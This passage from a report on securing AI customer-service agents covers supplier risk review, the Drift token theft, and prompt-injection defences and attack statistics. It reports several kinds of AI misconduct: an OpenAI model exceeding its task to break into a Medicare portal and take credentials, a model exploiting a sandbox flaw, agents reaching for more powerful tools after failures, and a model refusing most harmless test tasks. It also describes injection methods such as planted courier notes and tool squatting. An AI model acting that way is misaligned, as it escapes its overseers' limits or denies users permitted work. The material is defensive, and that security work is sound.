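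TITO (Threat In and Threat Out), built by Leath and Huang, runs automatically on each pull request. It searches the code for signs of an agent, such as calls to a language model, tool lists and memory stores, and traces how data moves between them. It then reports threats by STRIDE category and MAESTRO layer, and can block a change that introduces a critical one. It can also compare the new code with the old and show only the threats that the change adds. Leath and Huang say that every agent with tools has critical findings, so a rule that counted old threats would block every change.

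In a demonstration, TITO took about three seconds to scan an agent that had five tools, and found 24 assets, 169 data flows and nine threats. The most useful result was a path from a user's message, through the model, to tools that could run commands and read files, with no check along the way. The main critical finding is less convincing, because TITO reported that the program reads its OpenAI key from a settings file and sends it to an outside address, which is how programs normally identify themselves to OpenAI.

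Leath and Huang did not compare the nine threats with an expert's list, so we can't tell from the demonstration how many threats TITO missed or wrongly reported. They say developers who use it add more checks to their code, but give no figures. The tool also concentrates on the first three of MAESTRO's seven layers, and the code does not show whether a supervisor will trust a false summary.

In ASTRIDE, three AI models that can read images each examine a diagram and list threats, and a fourth model merges the lists. The researchers trained the image models on part of a set of about 1,200 software-generated diagrams. They judged the models partly by training and validation loss, a measure of how far a model's output is from the expected text, and noted signs that the model had fitted its training examples too closely. In the sample results, one model found only prompt injection before training,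 and afterwards also found poisoned context and unsafe use of tools. The paper calls the system accurate but doesn't report what share of threats it found in diagrams it had not seen. ASTRIDE would also miss anything absent from the diagram, such as the forgotten token in the PocketOS accident.

Amazon and the travel company TUI have described a system that uses Amazon Bedrock, a service for running AI models, to extend threat modelling to more than 100 teams. Shostack finds many of its design decisions interesting. The number of teams measures reach, but a tool given to 100 teams could still miss the same threat every time.

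These tools are hard to evaluate because no complete list of a system's threats exists. According to *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026), researchers usually compare a tool's output with an expert's model. The paper instead uses applications with known weaknesses, which gives a firmer standard but only covers those weaknesses.

The available results suggest that automated tools produce useful drafts. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested how well various models sort threats to 5G phone networks into STRIDE categories, which is easier than finding the threats. Larger models generally did better, but the improvement was neither consistent nor large enough to make them reliable. Newer models may do better. *scaling threat modeling with ai copilots*, a blog post by the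 vendor Dropzone AI, describes an in-house assistant. Developers could quickly correct its drafts, but the assistant had not reached the roughly 70 per cent accuracy that security engineers wanted. Here too, incomplete diagrams led to poor results.

The shop could run a threat-modelling tool on the refund agent's design before the session, then compare the tool's list of threats with the team's. If the tool misses the split refund and the planted note, the team knows not to rely on it alone. Any threat it finds that the six people in the session missed is a reason to keep using it.

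### Does early review slow delivery?

Engineers often object that threat modelling delays projects, and they are partly right. The refund agent's session takes six hours of staff time, but waiting for the session causes the longer delay. If the only security engineer has no free hour for three weeks, the project may be delayed by three weeks. The New York study timed the sessions but did not measure their effect on delivery.

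Much of the delay is avoidable. Low-risk agents need only the intake questions or a 15-minute first pass, which a trained engineer in the team can run the same day. A team waiting for a full session can keep building with test accounts and invented customers, as long as it leaves the credentials, tools, approval points and logs easy to change. For the refund agent, closing the split-refund gap is also worth a few hours of work on the refund tool before launch.

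A short pass is safe only if the answers on the form are right. At PocketOS, a team thinking only about the coding agent's intended job might have answered no to all four questions. An engineer can answer the fourth properly only by looking for every key the agent could find on the machine, which may take longer than answering the other three combined.

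## Bringing third-party risk teams in before a supplier is chosen

An engineer can search the shop's own machines for forgotten keys, but can't search the AI company's. For the parts of an agent that other firms run, the shop depends on what those firms show it, promise it and let it test. The third-party risk team collects this evidence, which can influence the choice of supplier only if the team starts before the engineers have chosen one.

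### The usual review cycle

Supplier reviews usually have six stages. Suppose the shop wants to buy payroll software:

1. **Intake.** The HR manager fills in a form about the product and the data it will hold.
2. **Ranking.** The risk team decides how much a failure would hurt. Payroll software holds everyone's bank details, so it ranks high. A library of stock photos ranks low and skips most of the remaining stages.
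3. **Questionnaire.** The supplier answers questions about matters such as encryption and past breaches, and sends its certificates.
4. **Contract.** Lawyers turn the important answers into obligations.
5. **Monitoring.** The team reviews high-ranked suppliers again each year and watches for news of breaches.
6. **Exit.** The shop takes its data back, the supplier deletes its copy, and someone cancels the accounts.

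This suits payroll software, which changes slowly and which nobody can use for real before the company signs a contract.

### Where agents break the cycle

With agents, intake often comes too late. An engineer with a company card can open an account with an AI company in minutes and have a prototype within days. By the time the intake form reaches the risk team, the prompt and tests have been written for one supplier's model. A serious objection would mean redoing them, so the risk team is under pressure to find reasons to approve.

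The team should rank suppliers by the actions their output can lead to, as well as by cost and the data they receive. On cost and data alone, the parcel tracker would rank near the bottom, because it is cheap and should receive only tracking numbers. But its replies go into a prompt that can lead to refunds.

A contract for a rented model usually describes a service rather than a particular model, and the AI company may replace or retire models while the contract runs. The refund agent could then start behaving differently even though every document in the supplier's file is still valid. If the supplier is reviewed only once a year, the change might go unnoticed for months.

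Suppliers can also add agents to products that the team approved long ago. Suppose the database supplier adds an assistant that answers staff questions in plain language and emails the results, perhaps announcing it only in a line of the release notes. Without buying anything, the shop now has a second agent that can read 50,000 customer records, including fields that customers typed, and can send data out.

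### Salesloft Drift and inherited access

A minor product can also have access to a major one. Salesloft's Drift runs AI chatbots on many corporate websites. Customers could connect it to Salesforce, where they kept sales and customer records. Each connection used an access token, a string of characters that lets one program into another without a password.

In August 2025 attackers used tokens stolen from Salesloft to copy large amounts of data from companies' Salesforce accounts. Krebs on Security (2025), a security news site, cites Google's finding that the theft ran from 8 August to at least 18 August. A Google analyst quoted in Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* said more than 700 organisations were potentially affected.

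According to Google, the attackers did not exploit any vulnerability in Salesforce's platform, so a customer could have reviewed Salesforce thoroughly and found nothing wrong. Reviewing Drift would have helped only if someone had asked what its tokens gave access to, as well as what data it stored.

The first warning was also incomplete. On 20 August Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift and Salesforce, which would cancel the old tokens, but did not mention that anyone had stolen them. Google warned about the thefts six days later. In between, a customer could have reconnected the two products as a routine chore and never checked whether data had been taken.

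Wiz's *Compromised Salesloft Drift tokens enable data theft across integrations* notes that the attackers accessed a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes as well as Salesforce, and it advises replacing the credentials of every app connected to Drift. A company can do that quickly only if it already has a list of those apps.

In the refund agent's design, the parcel-tracking firm holds no key to the shop's systems, but it would need one if it connected directly to the database to match parcels to customers. The database supplier offers only one kind of key, which opens all 50,000 records. Anyone who broke into the parcel-tracking firm could then take the shop's customer list.

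Opet (2025), the chief information security officer at the US bank JPMorganChase, warned of this pattern in *An open letter to third-party suppliers* four months before the Drift thefts. The letter gives the example of an AI calendar service with read-only access to a company's email. The service may save people time, but anyone who compromises it can read confidential messages.

### A joint process

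The risk team and the engineers need much the same facts, so they can share one process:

1. **Fill in one form.** The product manager and an engineer do this before the agent touches live data. To the four intake questions from the design stage, they add which outside services the agent will call (including free ones), which keys each side will hold, and whether an existing supplier will do anything new.
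2. **Share the map.** The engineering lead sends the agent's map to the risk team, which marks every component that another firm runs or can change.
3. **Write down the assumptions.** For each marked component, the two teams record what the threat model takes for granted, in a sentence that could turn out to be false. One example is "The parcel tracker's replies contain nothing that an outsider wrote."
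4. **Turn each assumption into a question.** They agree what evidence would settle it and what the shop will do if the answer is bad. Deciding this in advance makes it harder to wave a bad answer through later.
5. **Ask and test.** The risk team puts the questions to at least two possible suppliers where there is a choice. An engineer reads the technical answers and checks what a trial account allows.
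6. **Return the answers to the threat model.** Each assumption becomes confirmed, failed or unanswered, with a date and a link to the evidence. A failed assumption gets a ticket and an owner, as any other threat would.

While this goes on, the engineers should hold off on features that only one supplier offers.

The risk team may still need its standard questionnaire, which can include hundreds of questions about the supplier's business. Those questions are the same for every customer, so the answers can't show whether a courier's note might end up in the refund agent's prompt.

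### Ten questions for the refund agent's suppliers

The questions below go to the AI company, the database supplier and the parcel-tracking firm. The payment company stays on its ordinary review schedule because it already handles the shop's card sales and the agent reaches it only through the refund tool.

| Supplier | Question | Threat | Evidence worth having |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Can we stay on one model version, and how much notice do you give before you retire it? | A new version obeys hostile emails that the old one ignored | Dated version names and a published retirement schedule |
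| Model | Do you train on our prompts, and which of your staff can read them? | Customers' details reach people or models outside the shop | A contract clause, and the matching setting in the shop's account |
| Model | How did you test resistance to prompt injection? | A hostile email wins a refund | A report giving the number of attempts, what counted as success, and whether attackers could adapt |
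| Database | Can you issue a key that reads one record and changes nothing? | Someone steals the key and copies every record | A trial key with which an engineer tries to open a second record |
| Database | Do your logs show which key read which record, and how long do you keep them? | After a theft, the shop can't tell which customers to warn | A log exported from the trial account |
| Database | Can we keep new AI features switched off? | A new assistant follows instructions that a customer typed into a field | An administrator setting that is off by default |
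| Database | Which of your own suppliers can read our records? | Attackers get in through a company the shop has never heard of | A list of names, and a duty to keep it up to date |
| Parcel tracker | Who can change your MCP server's tools and descriptions, and who checks the changes? | An intruder adds a harmful tool or instruction | A change history that names the reviewer |
| Parcel tracker | Do your replies contain free text, such as couriers' notes? | Someone plants an instruction in a delivery note | Replies for a test parcel with an odd note attached |
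| Parcel tracker | What do you keep from the requests we send? | The agent sends customer details by mistake and the firm stores them | The storage period, and proof that a test request has gone |

The best evidence is something the shop's own engineer can try, followed by a report from an independent tester. A "yes" on a form is the weakest evidence, even from an honest supplier.

Suppose the parcel-tracking firm's sales manager says that replies contain only status codes. An engineer sends a test parcel with the note "leave with neighbour, ring twice", and the reply includes the note in a field the manager had never heard of. The assumption was wrong, so the engineers make the code around the model discard everything except the status and the date.

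The database supplier confirms that it can't issue a narrower key. The shop already deals with this by keeping the key in a small program outside the agent. The AI company offers dated versions and gives six months' notice before retiring them, which confirms the first assumption. The team enters the retirement date in the threat model.

The database supplier never answers the question about its own suppliers. The team marks that assumption as unanswered and treats it as failed. If the shop still wants the product, a named person has to sign off the gap.

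### What certificates attest

Suppliers often answer questions like these with a certificate. Beacon, the charity software company breached in 2026, had two, so it's worth knowing what each kind covers.

A SOC 2 report is an independent accountant's opinion on a supplier's controls, based on criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of those controls as of a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. Security is always in scope, but the supplier decides whether to include availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

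The reader of a supplier's SOC 2 report should check which system it describes, which tests failed, and which controls the supplier expects its customers to operate. The SOC 2 criteria do not require testing whether a model resists prompt injection. The report also covers a past period. Mark Townsend, a software executive quoted by Alger (2025) in *JPMorgan Chase & Co. CISO writes open letter to third-party suppliers*, points out that many suppliers offer an annual penetration test and SOC 2 alignment, although a lot happens inside their systems over a year.

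ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for managing AI within an organisation. A certificate means that an auditor found a working system of policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews. It is evidence that somebody at the AI company is responsible for handling a problem. It does not certify any particular model, and a well-managed company can still sell a model that can be manipulated by a hostile email.

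AIUC-1 is more relevant because it is a standard for AI agents and includes technical tests of the agent as well as an audit. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, the start-up behind it, also arranges insurance for agents, so it has a reason to care about losses but also a commercial interest in the standard's success. A certificate for a supplier's agent would not cover the shop's own refund agent, which has its own prompt, memory and tools. It would be useful if the shop were buying a finished support agent.

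These documents can save the risk team from asking basic questions about passwords and backups, but they give partial answers at best to the ten questions in the table.

### Component lists

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a list of the components in a program, with their versions and suppliers. If someone finds malicious code in a widely used library, a company can search its SBOMs to see which products contain that library. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its co-authors advise organisations buying agentic systems to consult two documents on SBOMs from the US agency CISA.

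An AI bill of materials adds the parts an ordinary SBOM may omit, such as models and their datasets. Two widely used SBOM formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can record these. The AI company is unlikely to give a small customer a full list of its training data, but the database supplier should at least be able to name the model behind its new assistant and the company that runs it.

The shop should also keep a list for the refund agent itself that includes the model version, the prompt version, the code libraries, the refund tool, and the parcel-tracking server with a saved copy of its tool descriptions. When something goes wrong, the engineers can compare the list with the previous month's and see what changed.

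A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists components but does not record who holds which credentials. Even a perfect SBOM for Drift would not have shown which Salesforce accounts its tokens could open, so the shop also needs the map of who can access what.

### Contract terms

Answers to questions describe a supplier on the day it replies. The contract should cover what happens afterwards:

- **Model changes.** The AI company gives notice before it changes or retires the version in use, long enough for the shop to repeat its tests. If it has to make an urgent security fix, it reports the change the same day.
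- **Incidents.** The clock starts when the supplier suspects a problem, rather than when it has finished investigating. The first notice says whether anyone may have taken credentials, and updates follow at fixed intervals. It goes to a named person and a monitored address.
- **Logs.** The shop can export records of its own agent's activity. The Elm Street fraud lasted about a month, so a supplier that deleted its logs after 30 days might have lost the record of the email that started it.
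- **Testing.** The shop may attack its own agent, on agreed dates if necessary. A supplier's terms may forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and the shop's hostile-email tests could look like a breach of them.
- **Data use.** The supplier does not train models on the shop's data or pass it to new subcontractors without permission. This has to be settled before the first live email, since it is very hard to remove one customer's data from a model that has learned from it.
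- **Deletion.** The supplier deletes prompts, records and backups within a stated time and confirms it in writing. The logs need their own period, because investigators may want them after the shop has left.

The parties also need to plan for the sudden loss of a service. After the Drift thefts, Google disabled Drift's connection to Workspace and Salesforce removed the app from its marketplace, according to Wiz. A customer whose contract with Salesloft had years to run could lose the service overnight. If the parcel tracker disappeared, the refund agent should pass claims about missing parcels to staff instead of guessing. Replacing the model would take longer because the team would have to repeat all its tests.

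### The Medicare breach and late notice

A notice clause may not help when an AI company's system harms an organisation that isn't using it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes the company's account. OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model, and had asked it to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. When the model had trouble finding the figures, it found a way into non-public parts of the portal, ran commands, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the model accessed anyone's medical records.

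Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out what happened next, using emails tabled in the Australian parliament:

| Date (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
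| 15 September | The agency confirms that the vulnerability exists |

OpenAI therefore took at least 29 days to report an incident it knew about. It emailed an inbox meant for public tips, which the agency's security staff checked once a day. The email said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but the company later listed credentials among what the model had retrieved. An early notice may contain mistakes, so a contract should require both prompt notice and later updates.

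No supply contract seems to have covered the breach. OpenAI describes the model as internal-only, so Services Australia was not using it as a customer. OpenAI did have small contracts with other federal bodies, including one with the Commonwealth Grants Commission that Startup Daily reported was worth 25,000 Australian dollars. A typical notice clause in such a contract would cover the service the customer had bought, not experiments on other systems. The refund agent's team could ask the AI company for a broader clause that covers any incident in which the company's own agents access the shop's systems.

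Organisations that have no contract with OpenAI depend on its goodwill or the law for notice of a breach. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, reports that the company now promises to notify affected parties immediately.

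Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* recommends that the government consider requiring AI safety incidents to be reported within fixed times. By November the government was planning mandatory breach reporting and a new regulator, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026).

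The shop can prepare for a warning from a stranger by publishing a security email address, having someone check it every day, and giving that person the phone number of an engineer who can switch the agent off.

### Tools that arrive without a purchase

A developer can connect a free MCP server or plug-in by pasting a few lines into a settings file. Unlike with the parcel-tracking firm, there is no bill, so neither the finance department nor the risk team hears about the connection.

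Attackers can exploit the way agents choose tools. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its co-authors warn about "squatting", in which someone publishes a malicious tool under the name of a legitimate one, or a very similar name. Agents also choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, so an attacker could attract an agent by describing a malicious tool as the most reliable choice.

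They first advise checking that each third-party component comes from a trusted source and is up to date. They want organisations to keep a register of approved components, allow only listed tools and versions, and check those regularly. They also recommend standard descriptions without persuasive language, readable logs of tool use, and rules that automatically reduce an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly.

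This is sensible, but the list does not explain how to decide whether a source deserves trust. For a small tool, a developer and a security engineer could spend 15 minutes on a few checks:

- Does the publisher's own website link to this exact download?
- Who can change it, and can we stay on one version?
- What access does it ask for, and does the task need that?
- Can an outsider write any of the text it returns?

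The review should begin when someone wants to connect a tool, even if the tool is free. The software that runs the agent can block anything missing from the register, and whoever issues keys can ask for the register entry first. Many developers will try to bypass the register if an answer takes three weeks, so simple tools need an answer the same day. These measures cover only new connections, so tools that are already running have to be found separately.

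### Financial-sector rules

Banks and insurers already have to do much of this. In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to most financial firms since 17 January 2025. These firms must keep a register of their contracts for technology services. Each contract must cover matters such as where the supplier processes data, how it will help in an incident, and how the firm gets its data back. When a service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also provide for audits and an orderly exit, and require the supplier to report developments that could seriously affect the service.

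A rented model will usually count as a technology service under DORA, even though the regulation has no separate chapter on agents. A bank that let an agent approve loans would probably need the stricter contract terms. A free MCP server that runs on the bank's own computers is harder to classify, because there may be no supplier providing a service and no contract to put in the register.

The United States relies more on guidance. In June 2023 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued non-binding joint guidance on suppliers. It covers planning, selection, contracts, monitoring and termination, and the agencies ask for more care where the risk is higher.

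A separate, binding US rule, in effect since 2022, requires a bank to notify its regulator within 36 hours of determining that a serious computer incident has occurred. A service provider must notify its bank customers as soon as possible after determining that an incident has seriously disrupted its services for four hours or more, or is reasonably likely to. The provider's duty applies only to disruptions, so a thief who copies data with stolen tokens, as in the Drift case, might not trigger it. A bank that wants to be told about stolen tokens should require this in the contract.

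Regulators amend these texts, so a financial firm should check the latest versions before it reuses an old contract template.

### What a small buyer can demand

In an April 2025 letter, Opet asks software suppliers to treat security as at least as important as new products. Opet argues that companies now depend on a few large suppliers, and that direct connections between systems have removed barriers that used to keep outsiders away from internal data. Opet calls for replacing reliance on annual compliance checks with continuous evidence that controls work, and urges customers to reject the current ways of connecting systems unless suppliers offer something better.

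A bank of JPMorganChase's size can put such demands into practice. Opet writes that the bank has cut off certain suppliers after they were compromised. JPMorganChase's *Supplier Minimum Control Requirements* (2025) lists that year's changes to its controls. Suppliers must tell the bank before they make changes that materially affect its services, protect their security logs, and run a penetration-testing programme. They must also promptly report any unauthorised handling of personal information. The same update removed an explicit duty to notify the bank of fraud and threat events, although other parts of a supplier's contract may still require this.

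The shop has no such influence over the AI company. It sends 10,000 emails a month, and if it asks for a special clause, the company will probably offer only its standard terms. *Some Thoughts Pat Opet's open letter*, a post on the security blog defensiblesystems, expresses hope that other large buyers will follow the bank's example. Alger quotes Mark Townsend, who similarly expects no change until more customers demand it. If they did, small buyers might benefit too, because a supplier that improves its product for a bank may give everyone the same version.

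Until then, a small buyer has its best chance before it chooses a supplier. The shop can compare the published terms of three AI companies in an afternoon and drop any that trains on customers' data by default. It can ask for the documents a supplier already prepares for banks, which take almost no effort to share. The parcel-tracking firm may be small enough to negotiate, especially if the shop asks for something specific, such as an email before each new tool goes live.

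The shop can also follow Opet's advice to reject risky connections without rejecting the supplier. For example, it can use the parcel tracker without giving it access to the customer database, though this is slightly less convenient. Some of Opet's other suggestions, such as hosting a supplier's software in-house, require staff that a small shop may not have.

If a supplier won't change its terms, the shop can still limit the data it sends. The refund agent doesn't need customers' phone numbers or dates of birth to decide a claim about a lost parcel. If the shop's code removes them before the prompt goes to the AI company, a breach there can't expose them.

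## What the available controls can and cannot stop

The shop can limit what it sends to its suppliers, but the refund agent still has to read whatever emails strangers send. Some of those emails will contain prompt injections, and no available control stops all of them, so the team has to combine imperfect controls and know how each one fails.

### Why prompt injection has no complete fix

Unlike a database, a language model has no built-in separation between commands and data. David C describes the main defences as attempts to add that separation afterwards, by detecting injected text, training models to prioritise real instructions, or marking which parts of a prompt are data. These make an attack less likely to work, but none offers the guarantee that parameterised queries provide against SQL injection.

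Hardy's confused deputy was a compiler, which a programmer could repair. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because nobody has an equivalent repair for it. He therefore advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and to reconsider using a model at all where they can't tolerate the remaining risk.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) calls prompt injection a "fundamental, unsolved weakness" of all language models. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

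At the end of 2026, the best models are much harder to trick than they were a year earlier, but there is still no complete fix. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios in the company's own tests. Later in 2026, a stronger automated attacker beat the same model in each of 40 coding scenarios, even with extra filters on. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

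### Lowering the chance and capping the damage

Some controls make a bad action less likely. Others limit how much harm it does.

| Control | Main effect | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model training and input filters | Lower the chance | The model ignores a hostile email, or never sees it |
| Narrow permissions and short-lived credentials | Cap the damage | A tricked agent can read one customer's record instead of 50,000 |
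| Isolation | Caps the damage | The agent's computer holds no keys to other systems |
| Fixed limits in code | Cap the damage | No refund over $200 goes out without approval |
| Limits on what an agent may combine | Either, depending on the design | A hostile email can't add a step to the agent's plan |
| Human approval | Lowers the chance | The supervisor refuses a false claim |
| Logs, alerts and stop switches | Cap the damage | Someone halts payments after a run of odd refunds |
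| Rollback | Repairs some damage | Engineers restore altered customer records |

Suppose again that the shop gets 20 hostile emails a month, that each has a 2 per cent chance of success, and that each can yield at most one $200 refund. The average loss is 20 × 0.02 × $200, or $80 a month. The worst possible month, in which all 20 succeed, costs $4,000.

A better model that halves an attack's chance of success brings the average loss down to $40, but the worst month still costs $4,000. Halving the refund cap to $100 also brings the average down to $40, and it cuts the worst month to $2,000, but it sends every claim between $100 and $200 to the supervisor.

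The 2 per cent is an estimate, and a fraudster who finds a wording that works can make it badly wrong. The cap holds even if the estimate is wrong, which is a good reason to settle the controls that limit damage first. David C similarly prioritises safeguards in ordinary code over attempts to keep malicious text away from the model.

### Model training and input filters

Developers train models to resist prompt injection by attacking them and rewarding the right response. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to carry out these attacks, because human testers could not keep up. OpenAI uses this model to find and fix weaknesses before wider release. OpenAI also says its latest models have "saturated" the commonly used tests, so a buyer can no longer learn much from a near-perfect score on one of them.

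This protection comes with the rented model and takes no engineering work, but the shop can't inspect or adjust it, and it may change with the next version. Training can also make a model too cautious. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks. The researchers suspect that the model associated the test environment, a well-known benchmark for prompt injection, with attacks. If so, it might refuse less often in a real deployment.

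Filters are separate programs that check text going into the model or actions coming out of it. David C is wary of filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can always rephrase them, and of any product whose maker claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

Filters also flag genuine emails. One that stops 90 per cent of attacks would catch 18 of the shop's 20 hostile emails each month. If it also wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the other emails, it would hold up about 100 messages from genuine customers, and somebody would have to read everything it flagged to find them.

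### Injection rates for 2026 models

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September 2026) has the most detailed figures. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios in which at least one succeeded.

| Setting | Attacker | Without extra safeguards | With extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web browser: 110 scenarios, 10 attempts each | Attacks developed against an older Claude model | 2.64%; 10 of 110 | 0%; 0 of 110 |
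| Controlling a computer's screen: 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | Automated, tuned to these scenarios | 0.07%; 2 of 14 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 |
| Coding: 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | Automated, tuned to these scenarios | 9.26%; 31 of 40 | 2.05%; 18 of 40 |
| Coding: the same 40 scenarios | A stronger version, trained for longer | 56.87%; 38 of 40 | 12.80%; 36 of 40 |

The safeguards in the coding and computer tests were filters that inspect a tool's output before the model acts on it. The browser test added a second filter that can block the agent's actions.

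Attacks on one model can therefore succeed 0.07 per cent or 57 per cent of the time, depending on the job and the attacker. Anthropic calls the stronger coding attacker highly permissive. It had trained on the test scenarios and had 200 tries at each, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target is set up and risks detection with every attempt. The 57 per cent is best read as a stress test, but a low score against a weaker attacker still guarantees little. The attack success rate against Opus 5, with extended reasoning on and no filters, rose from 2.68 per cent to 90.93 per cent when the attacker improved.

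An older safeguard also interfered with a newer one. When Anthropic's classifiers suspect that a request involves dangerous cyber security or biology work, an earlier model answers in place of Fable 5.1. In the hardest coding test, about 64 per cent of requests went to the earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, and every successful attack was among them. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. That comparison overstates Fable 5.1's resistance to attack, because the classifier had already removed the requests that looked most like attacks. But customers get the classifier and both models together, so the 57 per cent is the relevant figure for that test.

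Another test in the card compares models from different companies. Gray Swan ran 1,804 attacks across 37 scenarios, using attacks chosen because they had worked on several models. The chance that an attacker succeeded at least once in 15 attempts was 1.0 per cent for Fable 5.1, 4.8 per cent for Opus 5 and 9.2 per cent for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest model from another company. Most of the other models had rates between 24 and 53 per cent. In scenarios where the agent used tools, which are closest to the refund agent's work, Fable 5.1's rate was 0.0 per cent. However, the attacks were fixed in advance and had not been adapted to Fable 5.1.

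These numbers go out of date quickly. The Decoder reports a rate of 2.0 per cent for Opus 5 on the same benchmark at release. By September the rate was 4.8 per cent, on a test with nine more scenarios, 670 more attacks and a different setup. Results can improve just as quickly. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026, attackers using up to 200 attempts succeeded 78.6 per cent of the time when Claude Opus 4.6 was controlling a computer's screen without safeguards. The comparable figure for Fable 5.1 in September was 14 per cent, or two scenarios out of 14.

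In October, OpenAI published a headline figure of 97.13 per cent for GPT-6 Sol's robustness to instructions hidden in outside content, according to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. The figure for instructions typed directly by a user is 99.99 per cent. The first figure matters more for the refund agent, because the hostile text arrives in customers' emails. That figure can't be compared directly with Anthropic's, which come from different attacks. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, notes that its system card includes new prompt injection results. The shop should look up the results for the exact version it rents.

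### Two filters in a row

If one filter stops 90 per cent of attacks, a second one that also stops 90 per cent seems to leave only 1 per cent. Whether it does depends on which attacks each filter misses. The share that gets past both is:

P(passes both) = P(passes the first) × P(passes the second, given that it passed the first)

If two filters each stop 90 per cent of attacks, the first lets through 100 out of 1,000. If the filters fail independently, the second stops 90 of those 100, and 10 (1 per cent) get past both. But the attacks that get past the first filter may be harder to detect. If the second filter stops only half of them, 50 (5 per cent) get past both.

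The second filter's advertised 90 per cent success rate can still be accurate. Tested alone on all 1,000 attacks, the filter would miss 100, and in the second case the first filter also missed 50 of those. Of the shop's 240 hostile emails a year, about 2 would reach the model in the first case and about 12 in the second.

Filters that learned from similar collections of attacks will probably have similar blind spots. Anthropic's results show that a filter's value also depends on the model it protects. Against the stronger coding attacker, the extra filters cut the attack success rate for Fable 5.1 by more than three-quarters, from 56.87 to 12.80 per cent. For Claude Sonnet 5 with extended reasoning on, they cut it by only about a fifth, from 19.47 to 15.76 per cent. Sonnet 5 was the harder model to trick without the extra filters, and most of the attacks that tricked it also got past them.

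A team that buys a second filter should test it on attacks that got past the first. A different kind of control may work better. For example, a refund tool that allows only one refund per order will block a duplicate even if the email requesting it was worded to get past two text filters.

### Permissions, credentials and isolation

Narrow permissions work even when the model is completely fooled. The small program that holds the shop's database key still returns only one customer's record, so a hostile email can't make the agent read the other 49,999.

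This can't stop the misuse of a permission that the agent needs. An agent that can use the refund tool to pay honest claims can also use it to pay dishonest ones. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there. Security staff also have to check who the agent is acting for.

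David C relays a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A customer of the shop can see their own orders and file a claim, but can't approve it. Under this rule, the agent that reads the email could prepare the claim, but something the customer can't influence would have to approve the payment.

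The main drawback of narrow permissions is the work of finding out what each task needs. If the team allows too little, legitimate tasks fail, and in tests, agents have turned to more powerful tools after a failure. The team therefore needs to block access to those tools as well.

A short-lived credential expires after minutes or hours, so a stolen copy soon stops working. The Drift attackers used stolen tokens for at least ten days, which would have been much harder if the tokens had expired after an hour and the attackers couldn't renew them. Expiry doesn't help if someone tricks the agent while its credential is valid. The service that issues the credentials also becomes an attractive target, and if it goes down, the agent stops working too.

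Isolation means running the agent in an environment, often called a sandbox, that has no route to other systems. It would have protected PocketOS from the coding agent's mistake, because the agent would have had no powerful token to find and no connection to the live systems.

Sandboxes have bugs, though. One of Anthropic's partners, while testing the model behind Fable 5.1, saw it exploit a flaw to read files outside its environment. Anthropic rates the incident as low severity, but the partner then found that the previous model had used the same flaw, apparently without anyone noticing at the time. Isolation is also incomplete by design. A refund agent has to reach the payment system to issue refunds, so engineers must open a few connections for it, and each one needs its own limits.

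### Fixed limits in code

The refund tool compares the amount with $200 before it pays. An email can't make the tool skip this check, because the tool doesn't take the email as input. The check takes almost no compute, and an engineer can test it completely by trying $199, $200 and $201.

A limit covers only the cases its author thought of. The $200 cap alone did not prevent split refunds, so the team added the rule of one unapproved refund per order. Neither control would stop the Elm Street fraud, in which twenty separate orders each led to a refund of exactly $200. A limit on the total paid each day would stop some of those payments if they came close together, but the fraudster spread them over a month.

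Limits also block honest claims along with dishonest ones. After a storm that delays hundreds of parcels, a strict daily total would leave genuine customers waiting. Once claims reach the total, the system should send further ones to staff instead of rejecting them.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's rule restricts what an agent may combine in one session. It can have up to two of these three properties:

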